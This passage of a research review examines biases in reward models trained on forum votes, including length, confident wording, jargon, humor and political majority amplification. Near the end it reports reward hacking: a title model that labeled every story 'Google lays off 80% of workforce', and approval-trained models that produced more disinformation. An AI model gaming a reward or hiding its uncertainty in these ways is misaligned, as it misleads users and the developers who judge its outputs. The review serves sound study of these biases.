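| Assistant's average length, before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. For WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. For Stack Exchange, about half came from something other than length, even though its raw data favored longer answers more than WebGPT's did. This suggests that the reward model learned more than length from the votes. However, the Stack Exchange assistant's answers were already close to the maximum length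 when training began, so it could gain little reward by writing more.

The researchers also replaced the Stack Exchange reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to 250 tokens long. A panel of AI judges preferred the resulting assistant to the original one 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained on the real reward model. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original assistant scored 57%. These results cast doubt on both the reward model and the judges, since AI judges often prefer long answers.

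Singhal and colleagues reduced length bias in vote data by removing pairs until, for any given difference in length, longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The assistant trained on the balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before any reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary vote-trained assistant's answers 57% of the time. This result is fairly convincing because the judges may favor longer answers. However, the reward model's accuracy at predicting votes fell from 70% to 62%. Some of what it had learned from length may have been useful, and it also had fewer pairs to learn from.

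Another remedy kept all the pairs and added new ones, in which an answer that had lost its own vote beat a winning answer to a different question. A long, polished answer can't win such a pair on style alone. The correlation fell only to 0.37, but accuracy rose to 73%. The judges preferred the new assistant 58% of the time, though its answers were as long as before.

Neither remedy worked equally well on all the datasets. A reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT pairs was barely better than chance, and balancing RLCD hardly changed the correlation. The researchers found that their reward models were unsure about most pairs and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. A few easy pairs may therefore teach the model to rely on length even when the dataset is balanced.

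Larger reward models and more training seem to reduce the bias toward long answers. When the Qwen team used its reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, the average length of the picks fell as training went on, and the 72B model's picks were shorter than the 7B model's. Singhal and colleagues' reward model was small and was trained on less than 1% as many vote pairs. But the Qwen result compares later picks with earlier ones, so it doesn't show that the picks were shorter than the assistant's usual answers.

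Length appears to matter less on Reddit than on Stack Exchange. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model, DialogRPT, to predict which of two Reddit comments got more votes. Length alone predicted the winner only 53.1% of the time, while DialogRPT was right 68.3% of the time. Training on Stack Exchange votes is therefore more likely to teach an assistant to pad its answers than training on Reddit votes, although the two studies selected their pairs differently.

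### Whether other judges are more biased than voters

The usual alternatives to votes have length biases of their own. Wang and colleagues tested for this by trying to predict human and AI preferences in two ways. The first used only the difference between their reward model's scores for two answers. The second added differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages:

combined score = α × (difference in reward) + β × (differences in style)

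They fitted α and β to the labels in each test. If the labels depend on style more than the reward model does, adding the style terms should improve the predictions.

The style terms made little difference for labels from trained annotators, who had followed written guidelines, but a large difference for labels from Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4. That difference grew as the reward model trained on more votes. With style taken into account, the 72B model also did better than the 7B model on two of the three tests, an advantage that was not visible in the raw results.

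A large reward model trained on votes seems to be less biased by length and formatting than casual raters or AI judges. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared a model's scores with the labels and didn't ask voters to judge the same chatbot replies. The evidence also gives no reason to prefer votes to the judgments of trained annotators.

Tests with known answers can also be biased by length. In one programming test, the Qwen team found a phi coefficient of −0.62 between being longer and being correct for pairs of answers written by Claude 3 Haiku. The shorter answer was right in roughly four out of five pairs, so a reward model could have scored well by preferring short answers. The team removed the Haiku pairs.

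Attempts to correct for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but it often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

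Fein and colleagues corrected this length bias without retraining the models. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. For the OpenAssistant model, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across all five models dropped only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method should take little computation to try on a model trained mainly on votes, but Fein and colleagues didn't test that case.

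### Hedged and confident wording

Reward models tend to penalize expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test in which the OpenAssistant model scored different openings for answers about capital cities. Plain statements such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the plain and hedged openings implies a probability above 99% that people would prefer the plain one.

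The people who labeled the model's training data had a much weaker preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. They also slightly preferred plain statements to expressions of certainty. The reward model seems to have turned a mild dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty, much as Wang and colleagues' model exaggerated the voters' preference for length. However, the model was scoring openings without answers, which is an odd task, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to complete replies.

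Fein and colleagues used complete answers and found the same tendency. They argued that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five of their models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

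Reward models also respond to confidence expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a low confidence score (0 to 3) or a high one (7 to 10) to each answer. The reward models they tested usually gave a higher reward to the same answer when its confidence score was high, whether the answer was good or bad. They then trained a reward model further on pairs of identical answers with different scores, marking the high score as better when the answer was good and the low score as better when it was bad. An assistant trained with this reward model estimated its own accuracy better on school mathematics problems and solved slightly more of them.

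In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people decided whether to accept an AI system's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They accepted about 90% of plain answers, roughly the same share as for answers that expressed certainty, and looked up about 90% of hedged ones. An assistant can therefore mislead people just by leaving out its doubts, because they treat a plain answer as a confident one.

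None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on forum votes. The OpenAssistant model learned from both human raters' comparisons and synthetic comparisons, and the other studies don't separate votes from other training data. The closest evidence is about the votes themselves. Goyal and colleagues found that tentative wording lowers a Reddit post's chance of a high score. In the data that Gao, Zhang and colleagues used, "maybe" and "though" were among the words most typical of comments with fewer votes.

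Voters may have had good reason to mark down those comments, since people often hedge when they don't know the answer. But a reward model that learns to penalize hedging can train an assistant to stop expressing doubt without making it more accurate. Scoring hedged and direct versions of the same answers with the publicly available WorldPM would show whether votes have this effect and how strong it is.

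### Tone, jargon and vagueness

A more positive tone can also mislead a reward model, though the measured effect is small. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword about 1,600 pairs of answers while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% of pairs to 71% after the rewording. The odds of a new mistake were about 12% higher when the rejected answer became more positive, and 13% higher when the preferred answer became less positive. A 12% increase in the odds would raise an 8% risk of error to about 9%.

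This was again the OpenAssistant model, which is small and old by current standards. Three of the studies described here use it, so their results are less independent than they look.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful test of several features at once. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to tone that feature down again. Because both versions were rewrites, they differed mainly in the feature being tested. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the version that each of four reward models scored higher.

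| Feature | How often the reward models disagreed with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | More than 50% |
| Jargon | More than 50% |
| Lists instead of prose | About 15% |

The reward models scored lists highly, and people liked them too. Vagueness and jargon were more serious problems because the models' scores favored them far more than people did. The vaguest answers might replace a specific claim about how exercise reduces one kind of fat with general remarks about weight and well-being. Such an answer covers more topics and is harder to prove wrong, but it gives the reader less information.

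Some of these preferences started as slight imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices on the rewritten pairs, so the models had learned to reward features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote losing answers to add one of the unwanted features, then trained the models to keep preferring the original winners. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists, where the models had already been close to human preferences. Developers could make the same kind of pair from forum answers if they knew which features to target.

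The four reward models in this test learned from a curated collection, so it is unclear whether models trained on votes would pick up the same habits. Stack Exchange voters may well penalize vague replies, since these leave the asker's problem unsolved. WorldPM also got better at rejecting polished answers that were incomplete or off topic as it trained on more votes. Jargon could be a bigger problem, since many voters on a technical board are specialists who don't notice it. These predictions about vagueness and jargon are guesses until someone runs the test on a vote-trained model.

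### Jokes and other crowd-pleasers

Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like jokes more than the annotators of curated datasets do. It is less clear how much of that taste a reward model picks up. DialogRPT is one of the few models trained directly on Reddit votes at large scale. For that task, it used 40.7 million pairs of replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, with a clear difference in votes.

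"Funny," "lol" and "wow" were more common in comments with fewer votes, so the data doesn't show that all lighthearted comments do well. But people often use these words to react to someone else's joke, and a good joke rarely contains the word "funny," so the word counts are weak evidence about jokes themselves. When the model scored possible replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), it gave 0.61 to an offer of a free textbook and 0.17 to "Me too!", which suggests that it had learned to score helpful replies higher, at least in that case.

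Votes also seem to be a safer signal than the number of replies. Questions and remarks addressed to "anyone" or "guys" drew more replies, and reply counts correlated only loosely with votes, at about 0.35. A developer who rewarded replies instead of votes would encourage an assistant to provoke responses. But votes also have limits. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues asked people to compare machine-written replies, a combination of predicted votes and replies matched their choices only 63% of the time. Adding a score for how human the reply sounded raised this to 79%.

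A popular joke can become a bad answer. In an invented example, someone asks on Reddit why their smoke alarm chirps every minute. The top reply, with 900 votes, says that the alarm is lonely. The next, with 300, says to replace the battery, and to replace the whole alarm if the chirping continues. Most voters don't have a chirping alarm, so they value the joke more than the advice. The joke does the asker little harm because the useful reply is just below it.

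Turning the thread into a preference pair removes that context. The pair records only that the joke was preferred to the advice. An assistant usually gives one answer, so the joke would replace the advice instead of appearing above it. A reward model scores each answer together with the question, so it can learn that jokes suit some questions better than others. But an idle reader and someone kept awake by the alarm might type the same words, and the model would then give the joke the same score for both.

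An assistant that rarely jokes produces few jokes for the reward model to score highly, so humor is probably a smaller danger than padding or false confidence. Long reinforcement learning could change that. Under the formula for the ideal policy, if a joke starts out 10,000 times less likely than a serious answer but its reward is 1.0 higher, a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would leave the joke about twice as likely as the serious answer. Developers stop training well before that point and would notice an assistant that kept making jokes, but they would be less likely to notice a slightly flippant tone or a witty remark in place of a needed warning.

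The choice of forum probably matters more for humor than for length. Anthropic's 2021 training data included the subreddits Showerthoughts and tifu, where people post largely to entertain. A developer who wants Reddit's range of everyday questions could leave out such forums, or remove pairs in which a joke outscored a serious answer. Removing those pairs requires a way to recognize jokes, and dry humor would be hard to separate from the rest of a helpful answer.

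## Agreement with the majority view and political slant

Voters respond to opinions as well as to style. On a question about gun laws or rent control, many readers upvote the answer that matches what they already believe, and a reward model trained on their votes can learn to favor that belief. An assistant trained on the reward may then favor the majority view whoever is asking, which is called conformity. This looks like a serious risk because the majority casts more votes, but the evidence that votes have given reward models a political slant is much weaker.

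### How counting magnifies a majority

Suppose a forum's readers split 60–40 between two views, A and B, and someone posts an equally good answer in support of each. If 101 readers vote independently for the answer they agree with, the answer supporting A gets more votes about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's calculation again, except that neither view has to be correct. If readers also downvote the answer they disagree with, the gap in net votes doubles but the winner stays the same.

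Ordinary reward-model training uses only the winner. Over many such threads, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores is:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of threads that A wins. When P is 98%, the gap is about 3.9. If each label recorded one random reader's choice instead, P would be 60% and the gap 0.4. Counting the votes makes the gap nearly ten times as large, although no reader holds the view any more strongly.

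Under the formula for the ideal policy, policy training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), which equals (P / (1 − P)) raised to the power 1/β. The table covers the case where the old policy was equally likely to give either answer.

| Voters per thread | Threads that A wins | Learned gap | A's share of answers at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 | 60% | 69% |
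| 11 | 75% | 1.1 | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, a policy trained on single readers' choices reproduces the 60–40 split, while one trained on counted votes almost always supports A. With counted votes, developers would need a β of nearly 10 to restore the original split. A weak drift penalty can also nearly eliminate the minority view without vote counting. At β = 0.1, even a policy trained on single readers' choices supports A 98% of the time.

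An answer that explains both views fairly doesn't necessarily do better. If everyone who holds view A prefers the answer that supports it, the balanced answer loses 60–40, and counting votes magnifies that loss too. The balanced answer gets a majority only if more than a sixth of A's supporters prefer it.

### What weakens the effect

These figures assume many voters, equally good answers and a single community. Most real threads have fewer votes, and with 11 voters the gap is only 1.1. Herding also shrinks the gap, which falls to 0.6 if only three of the 101 readers judge for themselves.

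Some answers are also clearer than others, so suppose support for the A answer still averages 60% but varies between threads with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 101 voters, A then wins about 82% of the threads and the gap is about 1.5, which is still more than three times the voters' own gap of 0.4. This case is probably closer to a real forum.

Communities also disagree with each other, so pooling their votes combines several majorities. If 70% of the threads come from a community that favors A 60–40, and the rest come from one that favors B by the same margin, A wins about 69% of all threads. The learned gap is then 0.8, although the voters as a whole favor A by only 54–46, which implies a gap of 0.16. Pooling therefore produces a weaker slant than training on one community would, but it still exaggerates the voters' overall preference, much as winner-take-all districts can exaggerate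 a party's lead. A routine decision about how many threads to take from each community can also determine which opinion the assistant favors.

Kumar and colleagues named the community in the prompt, which makes one forum's majority less likely to influence answers for everyone else. However, the gap is just as large within each community.

Developers can also undo the magnification directly. Under the formula Cho and colleagues proposed, a vote of 61 to 40 gives a training target of about 0.60 instead of 1, which brings the learned gap back to 0.4. The reward model still scores the majority view higher, but only by about as much as the voters favored it.

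### Who votes, and whose answers disappear

Reddit's American users are younger on average than the US population, and those who follow news there lean Democratic. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, found that Reddit use is growing. MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma* reports that the share of adults who use the site rose from 18% to 26% in four years, and that people under 30 are far more likely than older adults to use it.

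In an August 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 63% of people who regularly get news on Reddit were Democrats or leaned Democratic, while 34% were Republicans or leaned Republican. On X, 42% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 56% were Republicans or leaned Republican. If the people voting on a thread about US politics split 63 to 34 along party lines, the Democrats' preferred answer would win a count of 101 votes about 99.9% of the time.

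That is an extreme case. HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2025), a reprint of Pew's figures, puts regular Reddit news readers at 9% of US adults, or roughly a third of the site's American users. Many of them may never vote on posts or comments, and many Reddit users live in other countries. A site-wide average is also a poor guide to any one subreddit, since r/Conservative and a forum for union organizers will have opposite political majorities.

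Pew's figures don't cover Stack Exchange or Quora. Stack Exchange has traditionally required people to earn some reputation on a site before they can upvote, and more before they can downvote, so its voters are mostly established contributors. This may improve the quality of votes on technical posts, but it also gives more influence to people who already fit in.

Downvotes can make a minority view hard to find. If all 101 readers in the example upvote the answer they agree with and downvote the other, A's answer ends at about +20 and B's at about −20, even though 40% approved of B's. Reddit collapses comments with very low scores, so later readers may not see B's answer.

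The Stanford rule for making pairs excludes B's answer because it has no net upvotes. This keeps the lopsided pair out of the data but also removes the minority view. Wang and colleagues' rule can include the pair, with B's answer as the loser. People who expect downvotes may also stop posting, and no pairing rule can recover their missing answers.

### How reward models score political statements

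Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favor one political side's opinions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning statement is that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

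In tests, three publicly available reward models all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest, UltraRM (13 billion parameters), had the strongest lean. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

The researchers then trained reward models on factual material. They combined three sizes of a base model called Pythia with four datasets: science questions, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models. Before training, they removed the little political content they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

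The lean depended heavily on the topic. For each topic, the table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the overall political effect in the researchers' regression to the adjustment for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Models trained on factual data |
|---|---|---|
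| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Each reward model has its own scale, so the numbers are best compared within a column. Existing models favored the left most strongly on climate and slightly favored the right on taxes. A community with a consistent ideology would probably not produce this pattern, though a mixture of communities might.

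Tone could explain part of the lean. In the clean-energy pair, the left-leaning claim is hopeful and the right-leaning one is a complaint. Revel and colleagues found that positive wording can sway a reward model. Fulay and colleagues say they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style between the two sides. They checked whether short word patterns could explain the lean in the models trained on facts, and found this likely for only one of the four datasets.

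### Whose survey answers reward models favor

Elle compared reward models with real people's opinions, using 493 questions from Pew surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Seven reward models scored every answer option, and Elle converted each model's scores for a question into percentages. The measure of how well a model matches a group is:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / (N − 1))

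N is the number of answer options. The distance is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's percentages into the group's. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

The models best matched less formally educated people from the American South. They also matched people with family incomes under $30,000 better than people with more extreme political views. The groups' rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

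This doesn't look like the profile of a typical left-leaning voter, but part of it may come from how alignment is measured. Suppose a reward model scores a question's four options equally, giving each 25%. A group that splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 has an alignment of 0.95 with that model, while a group with firmer views that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5 has an alignment of only 0.65. A reward model that scores all options equally would therefore appear most aligned with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. That would also help explain why the seven models ranked the groups similarly and matched people with strong political views poorly. Adding a dummy model that scores every option equally would show how much of the result comes from this effect.

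*EVALUESTEER* (2025), which used survey questions, found a different profile. Reward models systematically preferred responses that reflect secular values and self-expression over those that reflect religion, tradition and economic security. A reward model's apparent politics seems to depend heavily on the choice of test.

### Which of these models learned from votes

These audits can be evidence about the effects of votes only if the reward models' training data included votes. It did for three of the audited models and probably did not for two others.

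| Reward model | Who audited it | Forum votes in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | Fulay and colleagues; Elle | Yes, 26% of its pairs |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | Elle | Yes, share not given |
| WorldPM-72B | Ghazaryan and Dönmez (below) | Yes, Stack Exchange votes |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, large | Fulay and colleagues | None listed |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, base | Elle | None listed |

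*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that 198,556 of the 749,702 pairs in UltraRM's training data came from the Stanford Reddit dataset. The documentation for OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists the same dataset. The model's developers used only a tenth or a half of several other datasets but list no such cut for the Stanford pairs, so Reddit votes may be a large part of its training data.

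The datasets listed for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) and OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* include no forum votes. Both models used the WebGPT comparisons, whose questions came mostly from Reddit, but contractors chose the preferred answers.

Of the three models in Fulay and colleagues' test, UltraRM had the strongest left lean and is the only one known to have trained on votes. Its size or its other training data could explain the stronger lean as well as the Reddit votes could. The OpenAssistant model also leaned left, apparently without any votes, and relatively few of the votes in the Stanford pairs were about politics, because the pairs come mostly from forums where people ask experts questions.

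*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) audits 27 models, including UltraRM and WorldPM, on stereotypes and ethics. It does not cover left–right politics, on which WorldPM has apparently not been tested. In one test, each model chose between a sentence that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. UltraRM chose the stereotype 68% of the time, more than any other model in the audit, and WorldPM did so 55% of the time.

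The two models differed in other ways too. On stereotypes about religion, UltraRM chose the stereotype 69% of the time and WorldPM 45%. In a test where the sentences differed only in their pronouns, UltraRM preferred the male version 77% of the time and WorldPM the female version 59% of the time. These two models therefore show no consistent effect of forum votes on social attitudes.

WorldPM's results are also hard to interpret. It scored a relevant sentence with a stereotype higher than a completely irrelevant one in only 55% of pairs, while four of the five models the researchers studied closely did so in 87% to 95%. WorldPM may score isolated sentences unreliably because they look nothing like forum answers. If so, the test shows little about the opinions WorldPM would reward in a full reply.

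None of the three audits identifies a reward model trained on votes from Chinese-language forums. Testing one would be useful because the voters, the majority views and the rules on political speech would all differ. If votes cause political slant, such a model should lean differently from one trained the same way on Reddit votes.

### Other explanations for a slant

Some of the political slant may come from the base model. A reward model starts out as a language model and can keep some of its values, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found for models built on Llama and Gemma. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models leaned more to the right and moved left after fine-tuning, so later training probably contributes too.

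That contribution could come from paid raters or from labels written by AI models. The OpenAssistant model that leaned left had learned from both. If raters' opinions are responsible, replacing forum votes with paid comparisons would not remove the slant, and could make it worse if the raters are more alike politically than the voters.

The left-leaning slant of the reward models trained on factual data is harder to explain, because their labels recorded neither votes nor anyone's political preferences. The base model may have already associated factual writing with left-leaning positions, perhaps because the two often appear together in journalism and academic text. Training on facts would then strengthen that association. Alternatively, some left-leaning statements in the test may have been more accurate. That might apply to climate science, but it is a weaker explanation for the slant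 on labor unions, which was the largest of any topic for these models.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which most leading models leaned left, especially on highly polarized topics. Few of those models are known to have trained on forum votes, so the studies don't establish how such training affects political slant.

The tests used to measure political slant have flaws. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's answers depend partly on who seems to be asking. It also found that the Political Compass Test, a common questionnaire, has 36 right-leaning items and 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tends to agree with everything would appear slightly right-wing. Models still scored well to the left, so this imbalance doesn't explain their lean.

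### Facts and contested values

Amplifying the majority view can be useful when a question has a correct answer. If most voters know that human activity caused most of the recent warming, counting many independent votes will nearly always give the correct label. An assistant that states this answer confidently is more useful than one that treats both answers as equally likely. A reward model can favor a statement associated with one party because it is true, and an audit that counts every such preference as bias will overstate the slant.

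The same process works just as well for a popular myth, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases using votes alone.

Whether the government should tax carbon depends partly on facts, such as how much a tax would cut emissions, and partly on how people weigh the cost to drivers today against the benefit to others later. A 60–40 vote shows how one community's opinions are divided but doesn't settle the question, and recording only the winner discards that information. An assistant that supported the tax for a random 60% of users would preserve the proportions but wouldn't help anyone think about the issue. A better answer would usually give the facts, explain the main disagreement and let the user decide, although a partisan forum may not upvote it.

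Developers could check factual claims against evidence and leave out vote pairs in which the answers differ mainly in their values. Deciding which pairs to leave out is difficult because a single forum answer often combines factual claims with value judgments. An answer about raising the minimum wage, for example, might address both whether it would reduce employment, a factual question on which economists disagree, and whether some job losses would be acceptable, which is a question of values. The people or AI models that sort the pairs could also introduce their own slant.

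### An experiment that would isolate the votes

To find out what votes contribute, researchers would need to keep the base model and the text the same and change only the labels. They could collect threads on the same political topics from a community with a liberal majority and one with a conservative majority. For each community, they would train four reward models from one base model.

| How the preferred answer is chosen | What it helps measure |
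|---|---|
| The answer with more votes wins | The full effect of vote training |
| A real answer always beats an answer from another thread | The effect of the text and the base model |
| Each answer's chance of winning equals its share of the votes | How much counting adds |
| Raters balanced by political party choose the winner | How votes differ from paid judgments |

The researchers would then test all the reward models on paired political statements. Supporters of each side should write its statements, so that the test doesn't depend on an AI model's idea of what the left and right believe. The test should also include factual questions with known answers, to separate a political lean from a preference for accuracy.

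If votes cause the slant, the models trained on vote winners should lean toward the majority in their own community, and switching communities should reverse the lean. If the models from both communities lean the same way, and so do those trained without votes, the base model or the text is the likelier cause. If the magnification argument is right, the models trained on vote shares should lean in the same direction as those trained on winners, but much less strongly.

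Reddit's public scores combine upvotes and downvotes, so researchers could use them to create only a rough version of the vote-share condition. Stack Exchange releases more detailed voting records and has a board about politics, so researchers could test the effect of how votes are counted there, even without a matching pair of liberal and conservative communities.

Each reward model would need several training runs, because its political preferences might reflect chance differences between runs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suspect that gender preferences in reward models largely do. The researchers should also use each reward model to train a small assistant, because a reward model's preference for one slogan over another may have little effect on a full answer that includes both sides' arguments.

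## What models do when trained for audience approval

A reward model affects users only through the assistant that developers train on it. Several teams have trained language models to win an audience's approval and then examined what the models wrote. In most of these experiments another AI model served as the audience, but the clearest example of engagement bait comes from a small project that used real votes.

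### A title writer trained on Hacker News votes

In October 2024 Kyle Corbitt, founder of the AI training company OpenPipe, published a reward model that predicts how many upvotes a Hacker News story will get. According to Plushcap's *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best*, a summary of Corbitt's post, the model was trained on 114,000 stories. Its typical error was a factor of about three, so a story with a predicted score of 30 could easily end up with 10 or 90. It also overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones.

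The post covered only the reward model, with a story writer promised for later. In the Hacker News discussion thread *Using reinforcement learning and $4.80 of GPU time to find the best*, Corbitt (posting as kcorbitt, 2024) explained that the model had learned only from text posted on the site, not from linked pages.

Corbitt went on to train a title-writing model by reinforcement learning and described the results in a conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent* (2025). For about 1,000 steps the titles improved, at least in the judgment of someone who reads the site a lot. Around step 1,200 the predicted scores jumped, because the model had begun to title every story "Google lays off 80% of workforce" regardless of its content.

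In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Corbitt says the title-writing model first picked up harmless habits, such as capitalizing only the first letter of a title. Then its average predicted score jumped from about 3 to about 180. In this account, the figure in the title is 75% and the jump comes after roughly 100 steps. Corbitt also mentions using a web crawler to collect the text of about 100,000 stories, so the reward model was probably newer than the one from 2024.

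The reward model gave a high score to a title that had nothing to do with its story, even though the story was part of the model's input. The model had been trained on votes for real submissions, whose titles usually match their stories, so it had little opportunity to learn to penalize a mismatch. Rosset and colleagues added off-topic answers to their training pairs to fix the same kind of problem. Corbitt added a second AI judge that gave a score of zero to any title the story didn't support, and training then went smoothly.

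This is engagement bait learned from real forum votes, but the evidence is limited. Both accounts are informal, and the scores are predictions. On the real site, readers would soon have noticed a false report of mass layoffs. Titles are also meant to attract attention, unlike an assistant's answers, which are meant to help someone who has already asked. Corbitt argues that such tricks are easy to catch because a model that finds one uses it everywhere. That is true of a title repeated on every story, but during the first 1,000 steps the titles could have become slightly more exaggerated without anyone noticing.

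Developers have also trained models on real audience behavior outside forums. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ad-writing model trained on how earlier ads had performed. Its reward model picked the better-performing ad only about 57% of the time, but this weak signal still changed the writing. The ads tended to get longer, so the developers added a length penalty. They also used a second reward model and a small set of human judgments to choose which saved version of the ad-writing model to keep.

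Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model to write posts about articles for the social network Bluesky. They scored past posts by likes, reposts and replies, minus the author's usual engagement, so that famous accounts had no built-in advantage. They then rewarded the model for writing posts similar to successful past ones. This reward doesn't measure whether a new post describes its article accurately, and the researchers left a comprehensive evaluation for later. They acknowledge that high engagement can come from controversy or manipulation as well as from quality.

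### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured both approval and honesty. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one.

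The researchers compared two ways of training models on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most characters had chosen, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, it also learned to predict each character's comments. The researchers trained each model once on 1,024 examples and tested it on 1,024 others. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

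This training applies mild pressure, since the model learns only from the better of its own two drafts. It also uses no reward model, so over-optimization of a flawed one can't explain the results.

The audience then compared each trained model's messages with the original model's. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback, with relative changes in brackets.

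| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins against the original model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% (+40%) | 2.3% → 2.6% (+14%) |
| Elections: wins against the original model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% (+27%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26%) |
| Social media: wins against the original model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
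| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% (+16%) | 1.0% → 1.4% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% (+189%) | 7.8% → 5.5% (−29%) |

Under text feedback, the number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. For the two models together, the share of posts containing disinformation rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. El and Zou report an average relative increase of 71% across both models and both training methods, which is so large because Qwen started with so few such posts.

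Many of the other changes are tiny in absolute terms. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation is about four extra sales pitches. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent samples, only two of the ten changes in harmful content are clearly larger than chance would often produce. These are Qwen's rise in social media disinformation and Llama's fall. Still, nine of the ten went up, which is some evidence of a small general shift. The researchers averaged three runs of GPT-4o's check, but that doesn't show how much the figures would vary if they retrained the models.

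Two of the three headline comparisons in the paper's abstract also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 6%, but the abstract pairs it with a 14% rise that came from text feedback. For elections, the gain in vote share came from Llama, while the increases in populism and disinformation came from Qwen. The social media comparison describes a single run.

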